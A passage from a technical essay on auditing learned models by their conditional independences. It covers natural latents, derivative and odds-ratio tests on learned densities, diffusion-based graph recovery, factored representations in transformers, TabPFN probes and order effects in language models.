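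ExSPN assigns rows with a method borrowed from an algorithm that looks for the most probable combination of hidden values by keeping only the largest input at each sum node. The same analysis by Peharz and colleagues shows that this algorithm favours the shallower parts of a circuit. For example, suppose infected and uninfected patients are equally common, and so are the infection's two strains. A set of symptoms has probability 0.06 under either strain and 0.04 in uninfected patients. A patient with these symptoms is infected with probability 0.6, but the algorithm compares 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.015 for each strain with 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 for no infection, and chooses no infection. ExSPN probably inherits this bias. If so, some of its labels describe groups to which the circuit gives a lower probability than the alternative.

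### Other hidden variables for the same model

The hidden variables depend on both the circuit and the distribution. Desana and Schnörr point out that after a graphical model is translated into a sum-product network, restoring the hidden variables to recover the original factorisation is complicated and not always possible.

No other pair of types reproduces the three-symptom table, apart from the same two with their names swapped. But a circuit with four branches, one for each combination of fever and cough, also reproduces the table exactly if each branch has the right probability of fatigue. The branches are easy to name, and the labels match them perfectly. However, fever and cough are constant within each branch, so every independence the circuit encodes is trivial.

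In one circuit, the patient type makes the symptoms independent in an interesting way, but no single symptom identifies it. In the other, the four combinations are easy to identify but don't explain anything. A useful hidden component has to make the variables independent and also be easy to identify from them.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn these two requirements into formal conditions in *Natural Latents*, where "latent" means a hidden variable. They start from two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about the observable world but may use different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

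Their answer uses two conditions on a hidden variable Λ and two observables, X₁ and X₂, each of which may be a group of measurements.

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Anyone can estimate it very precisely from either of two distant regions, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about the other.

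The translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the observables into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, assign them the same joint distribution, and each have a hidden variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Under those assumptions, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One half of the proof shows why Alice's variable must be redundant. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, because the two are trivially independent once either is known. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

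For the other half, suppose Alice's variable can be read from either observable. Then X₁ and X₂ share this information. Bob's variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so it has to account for everything they share, including Alice's variable.

The argument also works approximately. If H(A | B) is the uncertainty in bits that remains about A once B is known, then

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_Bob) + H(Λ_Alice | X₁) + H(Λ_Alice | X₂).

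The first term on the right is the error in Bob's mediation, and the other two are the errors in Alice's redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The median of each batch records whether heads or tails came up more often, and the two medians are almost always the same. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair, while the first batch leaves none. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

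### When naming works

The patient type is a perfect mediator but not a natural latent, because the symptoms don't identify it well enough. Fever alone leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the type, and cough and fatigue together leave 0.26 bits. If another model has a hidden variable that makes fever independent of the other two symptoms, the theorem guarantees only that this variable leaves at most 0.73 bits of uncertainty about the type.

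If the clinic records 11 symptoms instead of three, each with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, sorting patients by whether they have most of the symptoms puts only about 0.03% in the wrong type, compared with 2.8% before. When the 11 symptoms are divided into groups of five and six, the five leave 0.043 bits of uncertainty about the type and the six leave 0.025, so the bound falls from 0.73 bits to 0.07. Any hidden variable that separates the two groups must therefore contain nearly all the information about the type, and a doctor's concept that separates them would be very close to the type.

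The extra symptoms do not improve the single label "fever." Among patients with a fever, 10% still belong to the second type, and cough and fatigue still share 0.091 bits. Only a label that combines several symptoms can improve.

| Label in the model with 11 symptoms | Labelled patients of the first type | Information shared by cough and fatigue, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None (all patients) | 50% | 0.32 |
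| Fever | 90% | 0.091 |
| Fever and headache | 98.8% | 0.004 |
| At least three of five symptoms other than cough and fatigue | 99.1% | 0.002 |
| At least six of all 11 symptoms | 99.97% | Less than 0.000001 |

The third label is a simple conjunction that ExSPN could produce, and it works well for the patients it covers, but it covers only 41% of all patients. Among the rest, 16% belong to the first type, and cough and fatigue have 0.15 bits of mutual information, so it would be badly wrong to claim the same independence for them. Adding conditions to a label tends to make its claim more accurate but also to leave more patients without a label.

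The last two labels are counts. They are easy to read, but a two-level decision tree can't express them. ExSPN's preference for short labels therefore has a drawback even when a hidden component is easy to name. A method that allowed "at least six of these 11 symptoms" as a label could treat all 11 as independent within that group and lose less than 0.0005 bits.

In one example, Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as a hidden variable behind 1,000 rolls. One roll reveals very little about the bias, but the first 500 and the last 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate. They recommend grouping observables this way because their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows.

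### Objections to natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, then some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂. In the symptom models, every combination of symptoms has a positive probability, so these functions must be constant, and a constant Λ doesn't make the symptoms independent. Even with 11 symptoms, the patient type is only approximately natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many distributions don't have a good approximate natural latent either. A hidden variable can also matter without being natural. For example, a genetic condition that barely shows in any group of symptoms fails redundancy, but a doctor may care about it more than any variable that satisfies redundancy.

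The theory's own developers raised a more technical objection. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near-agreement isn't enough. For example, a channel might take in a million random bits and put out another million. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their distributions diverge by only about 50 bits, compared with the million bits in the message, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. The message itself is very nearly a natural latent for Alice, while an empty variable is very nearly one for Bob because he sees almost no dependence to explain.

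Readers of the post questioned whether this is a defect. One argued that a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject, even if its result takes only a few bits to state. Others doubted that two models trained on similar data would differ in this way. The post suggests that the Kullback-Leibler divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. It also gives a way of constructing latents for which a bound exists, but the bound is weak and gets worse as the number of variables grows.

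An auditor can avoid the problem when comparing two circuits that define the same distribution, but the problem returns when the hospital retrains its model on new records, or when a doctor's expectations about patients only roughly match the model's. The new circuit might then give nearly the same predictions as the old one but need different labels.

The "stochastic" natural latent weakens the redundancy condition by not requiring each observable to determine the hidden variable. The developers conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error, and in 2025 they published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy describe finding a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours of work on it. The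 developers couldn't repair that step, but a year later they added a link to a new proof. The translatability theorem is unaffected because it uses only the deterministic version.

The direction of the theorem is a more serious limitation for explaining circuits. If the doctor's concept is a natural latent and a circuit's hidden variables together mediate between the same observables, then the doctor's concept is a function of those hidden variables. But the circuit may need thousands of them, and no single one has to correspond to anything the doctor would recognise. The theorem guarantees that a particular hidden component can be translated into the doctor's terms only if that component is itself a natural latent and the doctor's concept makes the relevant observables independent. Even then, someone still has to find the translation and put it into words, because the theorem guarantees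 only that it exists.

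## Reading independences from a learned density

ExSPN can build a tree because a sum-product network has product nodes to start from. Many learned models have no comparable part that marks two variables as independent. Examples are normalising flows, which turn random noise into data through a series of invertible functions, and diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. We can still compute a flow's log density at any point, and a diffusion model learns the gradient of the log density, called the score. Either the log density or the score is enough to test for one kind of independence.

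### The mixed-derivative criterion

Suppose a density p is smooth and positive everywhere, and let r stand for the values of all variables other than X and Y. If X and Y are independent given the rest, then

log p(x, y, r) = log p(x | r) + log p(y | r) + log p(r).

Only the first term contains x, and it doesn't contain y, so the mixed second derivative ∂² log p / ∂x ∂y is zero everywhere.

Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the slope of log p in the x direction doesn't depend on y. Integrating that slope gives log p = g(x, r) + h(y, r) for some functions g and h. For any fixed r, the density is then a function of x times a function of y, which makes X and Y independent given r.

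As an example, take a chain of three variables. X is a standard normal variable, Y is X plus noise, and Z is Y plus more noise, where each noise term is independent with variance 1. The covariance matrix is [[1, 1, 1], [1, 2, 2], [1, 2, 3]]. It contains no zeros, so every pair is dependent, and X and Z share 0.29 bits. Apart from a constant, the log density is

−½ [x² + (y − x)² + (z − y)²] = −x² − y² − ½z² + xy + yz.

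No term contains both x and z, so the mixed derivative in x and z is zero, and X and Z are independent given Y. The other two mixed derivatives are 1. In any Gaussian distribution, the mixed derivatives of the log density are the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix with their signs reversed. Here that matrix is [[2, −1, 0], [−1, 2, −1], [0, −1, 1]].

The score shows the same thing, since its x component, y − 2x, doesn't involve z. Differentiating the log density removes the normalizing constant, so the test also works for models that give the density only up to a constant factor.

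### Odds ratios for discrete variables

A yes-or-no variable has no derivative, but a comparison of four probabilities does the same job. The conditional odds ratio of two such variables is

P(1, 1, r) P(0, 0, r) / [P(1, 0, r) P(0, 1, r)],

and, if all four probabilities are positive, it equals 1 exactly when the variables are independent given r. For cough and fatigue given fever, it is (0.365 × 0.045) / (0.045 × 0.045) = 8.1. A cough multiplies the odds of fatigue by about eight.

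Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *Generalized Precision Matrix for Scalable Estimation of Nonparametric Markov Networks*. For discrete variables with more than two values, one chooses a reference value for each variable and compares every other value with it. Two variables are independent given the rest if and only if every resulting log odds ratio is zero for every value r of the rest. If one variable is continuous and the other discrete, such as temperature and cough, independence requires the slope of the log density in temperature to be the same with a cough as without one.

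Each odds ratio needs only four evaluations of the model, but the number of contexts can be enormous. With thirty yes-or-no symptoms, each pair has about 268 million contexts, one for each combination of the other 28 symptoms. In practice, one has to average over a sample of contexts.

### The Hessian score

*Learning non-Gaussian graphical models via Hessian scores and triangular transport* (Baptista, Marzouk and colleagues, 2021) defines a score Ω for each pair of variables as the average of the squared mixed derivative over the distribution. This Hessian score is named after the matrix of second derivatives and is unrelated to the score of a diffusion model. In the Gaussian chain, Ω is 1 for each of the two linked pairs and 0 for X and Z.

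They also prove that, in nats,

I(X; Y | rest) ≤ C² Ω.

The constant C bounds the logarithmic Sobolev constants of the model's conditional distributions. For a Gaussian, C can be the largest variance in any direction, but it becomes very large for distributions with well-separated clusters. For two standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the mutual information is 0.14 nats and the bound on it is 1 nat.

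Ω is easier to compute than conditional mutual information, which requires integrals inside other integrals. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many samples with the usual sampling method for conditional mutual information, but only 100 times as many for Ω.

However, Ω depends on the units of measurement. Dividing each variable in the chain by its standard deviation changes the scores of the two linked pairs from 1 and 1 to 2 and 6, while their conditional mutual information is 0.21 and 0.5 bits in any units. Baptista and colleagues standardise their variables for this reason, but an auditor would still do better to set a tolerance in bits and use Ω only to find pairs to check.

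Their algorithm, SING, fits a function that transforms the data into standard Gaussian noise, computes Ω from the resulting density, and removes links whose scores are too small to distinguish from zero. It then uses the missing links to simplify the function, and repeats the process until the number of links stops falling.

One test of SING used five independent pairs of variables with a "butterfly" distribution. In each pair, P is a standard normal variable and Q is P multiplied by another standard normal variable, so P and Q are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. With 2,000 samples and cubic functions, SING recovered the correct graph. With linear functions, which amount to assuming the data are Gaussian, it found no links. In another test on a star-shaped graph with five variables, quadratic functions gave almost no errors with about 10,000 or more samples, while linear functions failed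 to recover the graph at any sample size tested.

Zheng and colleagues train a model of the gradient alone instead of fitting a full density. They add a penalty that pushes weak dependences towards zero, and collect the results for all pairs of variables in what they call a generalised precision matrix. With 1,000 samples, their method nearly recovered the butterfly graphs, and it came closer to the true graph than its competitors on most of the randomly generated ones. On 12 variables it took 63 seconds, compared with 4,020 for SING, and they ran it on up to 5,000 variables.

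### Graphs from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns the scores of data with various amounts of added noise, and noise breaks conditional independence. In the Gaussian chain, a noisy measurement of Y doesn't give its exact value, so X still carries some information about Z. Adding independent noise to all three variables changes the mixed derivatives as follows.

| Variance of added noise | X and Y | Y and Z | X and Z |
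|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The missing link between X and Z is obvious when there is little noise, but when the noise has a variance of 10, X and Z look almost as strongly linked as X and Y.

In *Nonparametric undirected graphical model selection using diffusion models*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2026) show that this pattern holds generally under certain smoothness conditions, and they use it to recover graphs. They estimate the derivatives with Tweedie's formula. If the noise is simply added, the mixed derivative equals the covariance of the two clean values given the noisy case, divided by the square of the noise variance. So they take a noisy case, use the model to generate many clean versions of it, and measure the covariance of the two variables across those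 versions.

The division makes very low noise levels difficult to use. An error of 0.0001 in the covariance becomes an error of 0.01 in the derivative when the noise variance is 0.1, but an error of 1 when it is 0.01. Kwon and colleagues therefore combine 30 noise levels. They standardise the estimates across pairs at each level and cluster the pairs into two groups, linked and unlinked.

They prove that, for a fixed number of variables, a version of the method with a suitable cutoff recovers the right graph with probability approaching 1 as the learned score improves. In simulations with 20 variables, they report that the method did about as well as correctly specified parametric methods and much better than other nonparametric ones. But the comparison with SING is rather unfair. They ran SING only with linear functions at this size, because a single run with cubic functions took more than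 seven hours. Linear functions were already known to fail on the butterfly distribution, one of the four they tested.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method linked 640 of the 306,936 possible pairs of pixels, and every linked pair were immediate neighbours. Diagonal links ran mostly from upper right to lower left, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the slant of people's handwriting. This explanation is plausible, but nobody knows the true graph, so nobody can calculate an error rate for the links.

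They also analysed a year of daily returns for 28 industrial companies and found 15 links. Seven were among the 17 pairs that a business database lists as competitors, whereas 15 random links would include fewer than one on average. Four were among the database's 25 customer-supplier pairs. The method missed 59% of the competitor pairs, and 53% of the links it reported were not between listed competitors. But companies can have related share prices without competing, so these percentages don't really measure errors about conditional independence.

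### When the trained model is the object

All three studies fit a model only to recover the graph behind the data. An auditor who wants to explain the model itself can use the same mathematics, but some results that count as errors in these studies would then be correct.

An experiment by Baptista and colleagues shows how the graph of a fitted model can differ from the graph of the data. They took a Gaussian chain of three variables and cubed each one, which leaves the graph unchanged. A Gaussian model can't represent the cubed data exactly, and the best-fitting one has a weak dependence between the two ends of the chain. With a moderate number of samples, SING treated this dependence as noise and gave the right graph. With very large samples, it detected the dependence and added a link between the ends. That link is false for the data but present in the fitted model, although the two ends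 share only about 0.00006 bits given the middle variable.

SING's cutoff allows for uncertainty from limited records. An auditor can draw as many samples from the model as needed, so they only have to decide how much dependence to ignore. Baptista and colleagues faced a similar decision with a simulated weather system of 15 positions where, strictly speaking, every position depends on every other. They added a constant to the cutoff to keep only the stronger links.

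Zheng and colleagues' penalty is unsuitable for an audit, because training with it would change the model. The diffusion method needs no further training, but its clustering step always produces two groups, even if every pair is linked or none is. Standardising the estimates also discards their absolute size, so an auditor would need to keep the original values. An auditor could instead differentiate a diffusion model's score directly, but a neural network's output need not be the exact gradient of any log density, so the derivative of the x component with respect to z may differ from that of the z component with respect to x.

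### Where the criterion fails

The criterion tests only for independence given all the other variables. In the version of the lending model with income, the odds ratio between approval and group in the marked postcode is 9 for high earners and 1/9 for low earners. Summing out income gives an odds ratio of 1. The criterion would detect the dependence given postcode and income but miss the independence given postcode alone. Finding that independence requires marginalising over income first, which is usually hard in a flow or a diffusion model.

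If the density is positive everywhere, the results for individual pairs can be combined into a Markov network, and every separation in that network is a real independence. This can fail when some combinations have probability zero. Suppose again that postcode and branch code determine each other. Approval is then independent of postcode given the branch code, and of branch code given the postcode. A graph built pair by pair would link approval to neither, even if approval depends on location.

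Ω can also be misleadingly small when the density is merely close to zero in places. Suppose a model has two equally common patient types and two blood measurements. Within each type the measurements are independent with variance 1, and both have mean 3 in one type and −3 in the other. Their mutual information is about 0.99 bits, because either measurement almost always identifies the type. But Ω is below 0.002, compared with 0.22 for a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. The mixed derivative is large only in the gap between the two clusters, where there are almost no patients to average over. The bound on conditional mutual information still holds, but only because C is very large.

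Sharp corners in the density cause a similar problem. If log p is −|x| − |y − x| plus a constant, the mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the line y = x, where it doesn't exist. A test at random points would indicate independence, although y depends on x. Neural networks made of piecewise linear units can produce log densities of this kind. An odds ratio calculated from the density at four points avoids the problem. With x and y each set to 0 and 1, the ratio is about 7.4. Four well-chosen points, two of them in the clusters, would also reveal the dependence between the blood measurements.

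### Derivatives that vanish only in a region

In the drug example, the odds ratio between allergy and rash is 1 among patients who don't take the drug and 28.5 among those who do. The criterion can therefore detect context-specific independence when applied to each context separately instead of averaged over contexts.

Suppose X, Y and Z are continuous, and the mixed derivative of the log density with respect to x and y is zero for all x and y whenever Z is negative. X and Y are then independent given any particular negative value of Z, but they may still be dependent among all cases with negative Z. For example, if Z is a standard normal variable and X and Y are each Z plus independent noise, X and Y are independent given the exact value of Z but have a covariance of about 0.36 among the cases where Z is negative. Labeling a branch of a CSI-tree "Z < 0" would therefore wrongly imply that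 X and Y are independent among those cases.

The derivative may also be zero only for certain values of X and Y themselves, such as when temperature and heart rate are both in their normal ranges. The two readings are then independent among patients in that rectangle, given the other variables, but not necessarily among other patients. The region has to be a rectangle. Selecting patients by the sum of their two readings, for example, would make the readings dependent, because the sum is a common effect of both.

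A mixed derivative of zero at isolated points shows nothing about independence. In the butterfly distribution, the mixed derivative is 2q/p³, which is zero wherever q is zero, even though P determines how widely Q varies. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) rules out a similar coincidence by assuming that a certain first derivative is zero everywhere if it is zero at the point being tested. An auditor can instead evaluate the mixed derivative at other points.

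## Independence structure inside transformers

Odds ratios and mixed derivatives can be computed from a model's probabilities alone. A transformer also has an internal state called the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in a text that every layer reads and adds to. If the network kept information about independent things in separate parts of the list, an auditor could perhaps read independences from it, much as they can from a circuit's product nodes.

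### Predictive vectors

Suppose a network reads a patient's symptoms one at a time, and the patients follow the three-symptom model. The first type has probability 0.9 after a fever, 0.988 after a fever and a cough, and 0.5 after a fever without a cough. The earlier symptoms help predict the next one only through this probability, so "fever but no cough" and "cough but no fever" lead to the same predictions.

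Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call such a summary of a context a predictive vector. They treat text as the output of a hidden process with a matrix T(x) for each token x. In the simplest case, each entry of the matrix is the probability that the process emits x while moving from one hidden state to another. To get the predictive vector, one takes the initial probabilities of the hidden states, η₀, multiplies by the matrix of each token in turn, and rescales the result to add up to one:

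η = η₀ T(x₁) T(x₂) ⋯ T(xₗ) / total.

Two contexts with the same predictive vector give every continuation the same probability.

When the hidden process has several parts, or factors, a network could represent them in two ways. A joint representation has a probability for every combination of the factors' states. A factored representation has a separate predictive vector for each factor, in its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. With five factors of three states each, the joint form needs 3⁵ = 243 probabilities, 242 of them free because they sum to one. The factored form needs only 5 × 2 = 10 free numbers, two for each factor.

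### When separate tracking loses nothing

Shai and colleagues call a process conditionally independent if every token's matrix is a tensor product of one matrix per factor. For two factors, this means that the entry for moving from states (s₁, s₂) to (t₁, t₂) is T₁(s₁, t₁) × T₂(s₂, t₂). If the current predictive vector is also a product, η₁(s₁) η₂(s₂), the next one before rescaling is

Σ η₁(s₁) η₂(s₂) T₁(s₁, t₁) T₂(s₂, t₂) = [Σ η₁(s₁) T₁(s₁, t₁)] × [Σ η₂(s₂) T₂(s₂, t₂)],

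where the sum on the left runs over both s₁ and s₂. This is again a product, and rescaling doesn't change that. The same step works for every later token, so a network that starts from a product can update each factor separately and recover the joint probabilities at any time by multiplying.

### Five hidden factors and 433 tokens

To find out which form networks use, Shai and colleagues generated data from five independent factors. Three have three hidden states each. The other two have no finite set of hidden states, but a vector of three numbers summarises the past of each. At each step, three factors each emit one of three symbols, the other two each emit one of four, and a single token represents all five symbols. This gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. Nothing in the data indicates that a token stands for five separate symbols.

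In a four-layer transformer trained to predict the next token, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream fell from about 100 before training and levelled off at 11. The factored form predicts 10. The joint form predicts 135 rather than 242, its total number of dimensions, because many of them vary little.

This network had only 120 numbers at each position, too few to hold the full joint form. Wider networks, with up to 480 numbers, are more informative because they had plenty of room for the joint form and still ended up with the factored one.

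Linear regression also recovered each factor's predictive vector from the residual stream, but this doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses. A single factor's probabilities are sums of the joint probabilities, and summing is linear, so the regression would succeed with either form. The evidence for factoring comes from the number of dimensions each factor uses and the angles between different factors' directions. When the researchers varied one factor at a time and held the other four fixed, the dimensions for the five factors added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the data together, so the factors shared few directions. During training, each factor's two leading directions also became nearly perpendicular to those of the other factors.

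Simple recurrent networks, an older design, gave similar results when they were small. Networks twice that size used about 16 dimensions, still far below the joint prediction.

### Factors that influence one another

In a second experiment, the factors formed a chain, and each factor's transition probabilities depended on the symbol that the previous factor had just emitted. The network again used about 10 dimensions. Tracking each factor separately still loses no information, because the token reveals all five symbols. The first factor's symbol determines the second factor's transition probabilities, so the first factor's hidden state adds no information about them.

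Two factors can therefore be related even if they occupy separate subspaces. The factors in the chain are dependent and become independent only given the context, just as group and approval in the lending model become independent only given postcode. An explanation based on such a network has to include the condition "given everything read so far".

### A factored state for data that do not factor

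In the third experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones and did not mark which. Separate tracking does lose information in this case.

A medical example shows why this creates dependence. A patient has each of two unrelated conditions with probability 0.5, and a separate test for each is right 90% of the time. If both tests are positive, each condition has probability 0.9, and the probability of having both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose instead that half of all records contain two random results in place of the real ones. After two positive results, each condition has probability 0.70, but the probability of having both is 0.53, which is higher than 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Learning that the patient has one condition suggests that the record is genuine, which makes the other positive result more credible.

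The researchers trained networks at eight noise levels, from 0% to 50% random tokens. At every level, the residual stream collapsed to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, it stayed near 10 dimensions. With 10% or more, it slowly expanded and the predictions improved, so the factored state had been leaving out information that the network could use.

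The study's most important result for an auditor is that a network can represent things separately even though they are dependent in the data. This can happen early in training, and perhaps permanently when the dependence is weak. An auditor who inferred independences from the network's internal state would then report some that don't hold in the data.

These independences may not hold in the network's predictions either. The dimensions outside the 95% could carry some of the missing dependence, and the output layer can create dependence from separate vectors. For example, if someone remembers only that each condition has probability 0.9, but knows that half of all records are random, they should assign probability 0.461 to two positive results when both tests are repeated. Independence would give 0.436.

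### Decoded, used and obeyed

Suppose a transformer has learned to predict loan approvals. Someone who claims that it "contains" the independence of approval and group given postcode could mean any of these:

- Decoded: a separate program can recover this relationship from the transformer's activations.
- Used: changing the activations that hold the relationship changes the predictions accordingly.
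- Obeyed: applicants from both groups in the same postcode get the same probability of approval.

Only the last is a fact about the learned distribution, as opposed to the machinery, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

Decoding alone is weak evidence that a transformer has learned a representation or uses it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) examines transformers trained on the output of interacting hidden agents. A linear readout of the agents' predictive vectors accounted for at least 83% of their variation before training and at least 99.8% afterwards. The researchers also replaced these vectors inside the trained network and concluded that its predictions rely on them.

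A network can also hold information that its predictions don't fully reflect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested the language model Qwen3.5-9B on sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. The probabilities of the hidden states could be decoded from Qwen's activations, but its predictions matched those of a simpler model with a shorter memory.

### TabPFN

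TabPFN is a transformer that reads a table of examples together with a new row and predicts the new row's label without further training. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables generated from causal graphs, so it is a natural place to look for such graphs.

*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) left TabPFN unchanged and trained a decoder to turn its activations into a graph. The decoder had 3.6 million trainable parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 tables per step. On 500 new tables with 5 to 20 columns, it ranked the possible arrows almost as well as AVICI, a network designed for this task, and better than three statistical algorithms. Layers 4 to 6 of TabPFN's 12 gave the best graphs. Replacing TabPFN's trained weights with random ones gave worse graphs, so its training contributed to the decoder's accuracy.

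However, the decoder's design mattered about as much as TabPFN's weights, and the decoder, trained on about three million tables, may infer much of the graph itself. The tables also included experimental data, labelled as such, which can reveal causal directions that a joint distribution alone does not determine. The decoded graph therefore describes the process that generated the table, and TabPFN's predictions may not be consistent with it.

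A decoder trained on one table may not work on another. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), probes that decoded a formula's coefficients from TabPFN's activations worked well within a single fit but failed on other fits.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a later version, TabPFN-2.5, affect its predictions. On two synthetic tasks, they disabled its attention heads, which move information between columns, one at a time. Each layer has three heads.

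| | Target a × b + c | Square of the sum of 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0, largest effect | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| Head 1, largest effect | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| Head 2, largest effect | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

The effects are in standard deviations. Head 2 has the largest effect on both tasks, but at opposite ends of the network, so these results don't justify assigning it a fixed role. In layer 0, Head 0 concentrates its attention on a few columns about as strongly as Head 2 does, yet disabling Head 0 there has almost no effect. Attention patterns between columns are therefore not enough to determine which columns matter.

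Gupta and colleagues also ran the model on corrupted data and replaced a layer's entire state with the state from a clean run. This restored almost 100% of the prediction whichever layer they replaced, which they take as a sign that the information is widely distributed. But the later layers compute everything from the replaced state, so the result was almost guaranteed.

In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and gave TabPFN a causal graph, increasing the attention from the prediction to the columns the graph marks as relevant. On synthetic data whose distribution shifted between training and testing, this raised the AUROC by 0.011. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.) A random graph brought no gain, and the gain from the causal graph suggests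 that TabPFN was not already fully using the right graph. Changing the attention between the other columns had almost no effect on predictions, so altering how TabPFN relates those columns may not change its predictions.

Li and colleagues also report results for an independence test based on TabPFN. To decide whether Y is independent of X given Z, the test draws artificial values of Y from TabPFN's prediction given Z and checks whether the real Y is more closely related to X than the artificial values are. On linear data where the independence holds, the test should reject independence about 5% of the time, but it did so 80% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to missing values, but the rate was also 80% when no values were missing. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on TabPFN's predictions to identify the independences in a table.

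### Language models and the order of questions

TabPFN predicts one column at a time, and nothing guarantees that its predictions for different columns are consistent with a single joint distribution. Language models have the same problem. A left-to-right model defines a single joint distribution over texts by the chain rule, but a patient's symptoms can be listed with the cough first or the fatigue first, and the model can assign these two texts different probabilities.

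Suppose a language model gives a cough a probability of 0.3 and fatigue a probability of 0.5 when nothing else is known. If the prompt states that the patient has fatigue, or that they don't, the probability of a cough is 0.5. The probability of fatigue is 0.8 if the prompt states that the patient has a cough and 0.2 if it states that they don't. In this model, cough is independent of fatigue, but fatigue depends on cough. No joint distribution allows this, because independence is symmetric.

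One can still use these answers to generate patients, but the result depends on the procedure.

| Procedure | Both symptoms | Neither symptom | Shared information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue first, then cough | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cough first, then fatigue | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Random order for each patient | 0.245 | 0.405 | 0.06 |
| Gibbs sampling | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.07 |

Gibbs sampling starts with any pair of values for the two symptoms, picks one symptom at random, redraws it given the other, and repeats many times. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, apply it to language models. They point out that the process settles into a unique distribution even if the model's answers don't fit any joint distribution, as long as every value always has a positive probability. They describe this distribution as a compromise among the model's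 conditional probabilities. It equals the random-order distribution if the probabilities don't depend on the order of the variables, but they stress that this condition generally fails.

In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B for independent random integers from 0 to 99. Separate requests produced a badly skewed distribution. Requesting many numbers at once produced a better spread, but the numbers were correlated. Gibbs sampling reduced both problems in the base model, but some bias remained in the version trained to follow instructions.

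They also had models judge 64 candidate answers together as true or false, on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the proportion of correct judgements.

| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama 8B | TruthfulQA, OLMo 32B | GSM8K, Llama 8B | GSM8K, OLMo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.533 | 0.604 |
| Fixed order | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 0.783 |
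| Random order | 0.720 | 0.706 | 0.792 | 0.803 |
| Gibbs sampling | 0.744 | 0.776 | 0.888 | 0.869 |

With only four answers at a time, Gibbs sampling beat random order by less than two percentage points on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama's accuracy from 0.670 to 0.708 but slightly lowered OLMo's.

Diffusion language models can fill in the words of a text in any order, and the order affects the probability they assign to a fixed text. According to *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026), the log-probability that LLaDA-2.1 gives a text changes by up to 0.49 nats per token depending on the order. Over 20 tokens, a difference of that size would change the probability by a factor of about 18,000. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (2026) points out more generally that when a model's conditional probabilities are incompatible, the distribution depends on the rule that chooses the order.

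### Which distribution to explain

Choi and colleagues suggest that a language model's conditional probabilities reflect its knowledge more faithfully than any single pass of generation does. Their accuracy results support this as a claim about knowledge. But an explanation has to describe the model even where the model is wrong, so higher accuracy doesn't make the Gibbs distribution the right one to explain.

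An auditor should explain the distribution that people will use. If a hospital has a model write patient records with fatigue first, the explanation should describe that order. In the example, it would correctly report that the symptoms are independent. If doctors ask about one symptom at a time, there may be no joint distribution to explain, and the auditor can only list how each answer depends on the facts in the prompt. The explanation should also specify the wording and the order of the variables.

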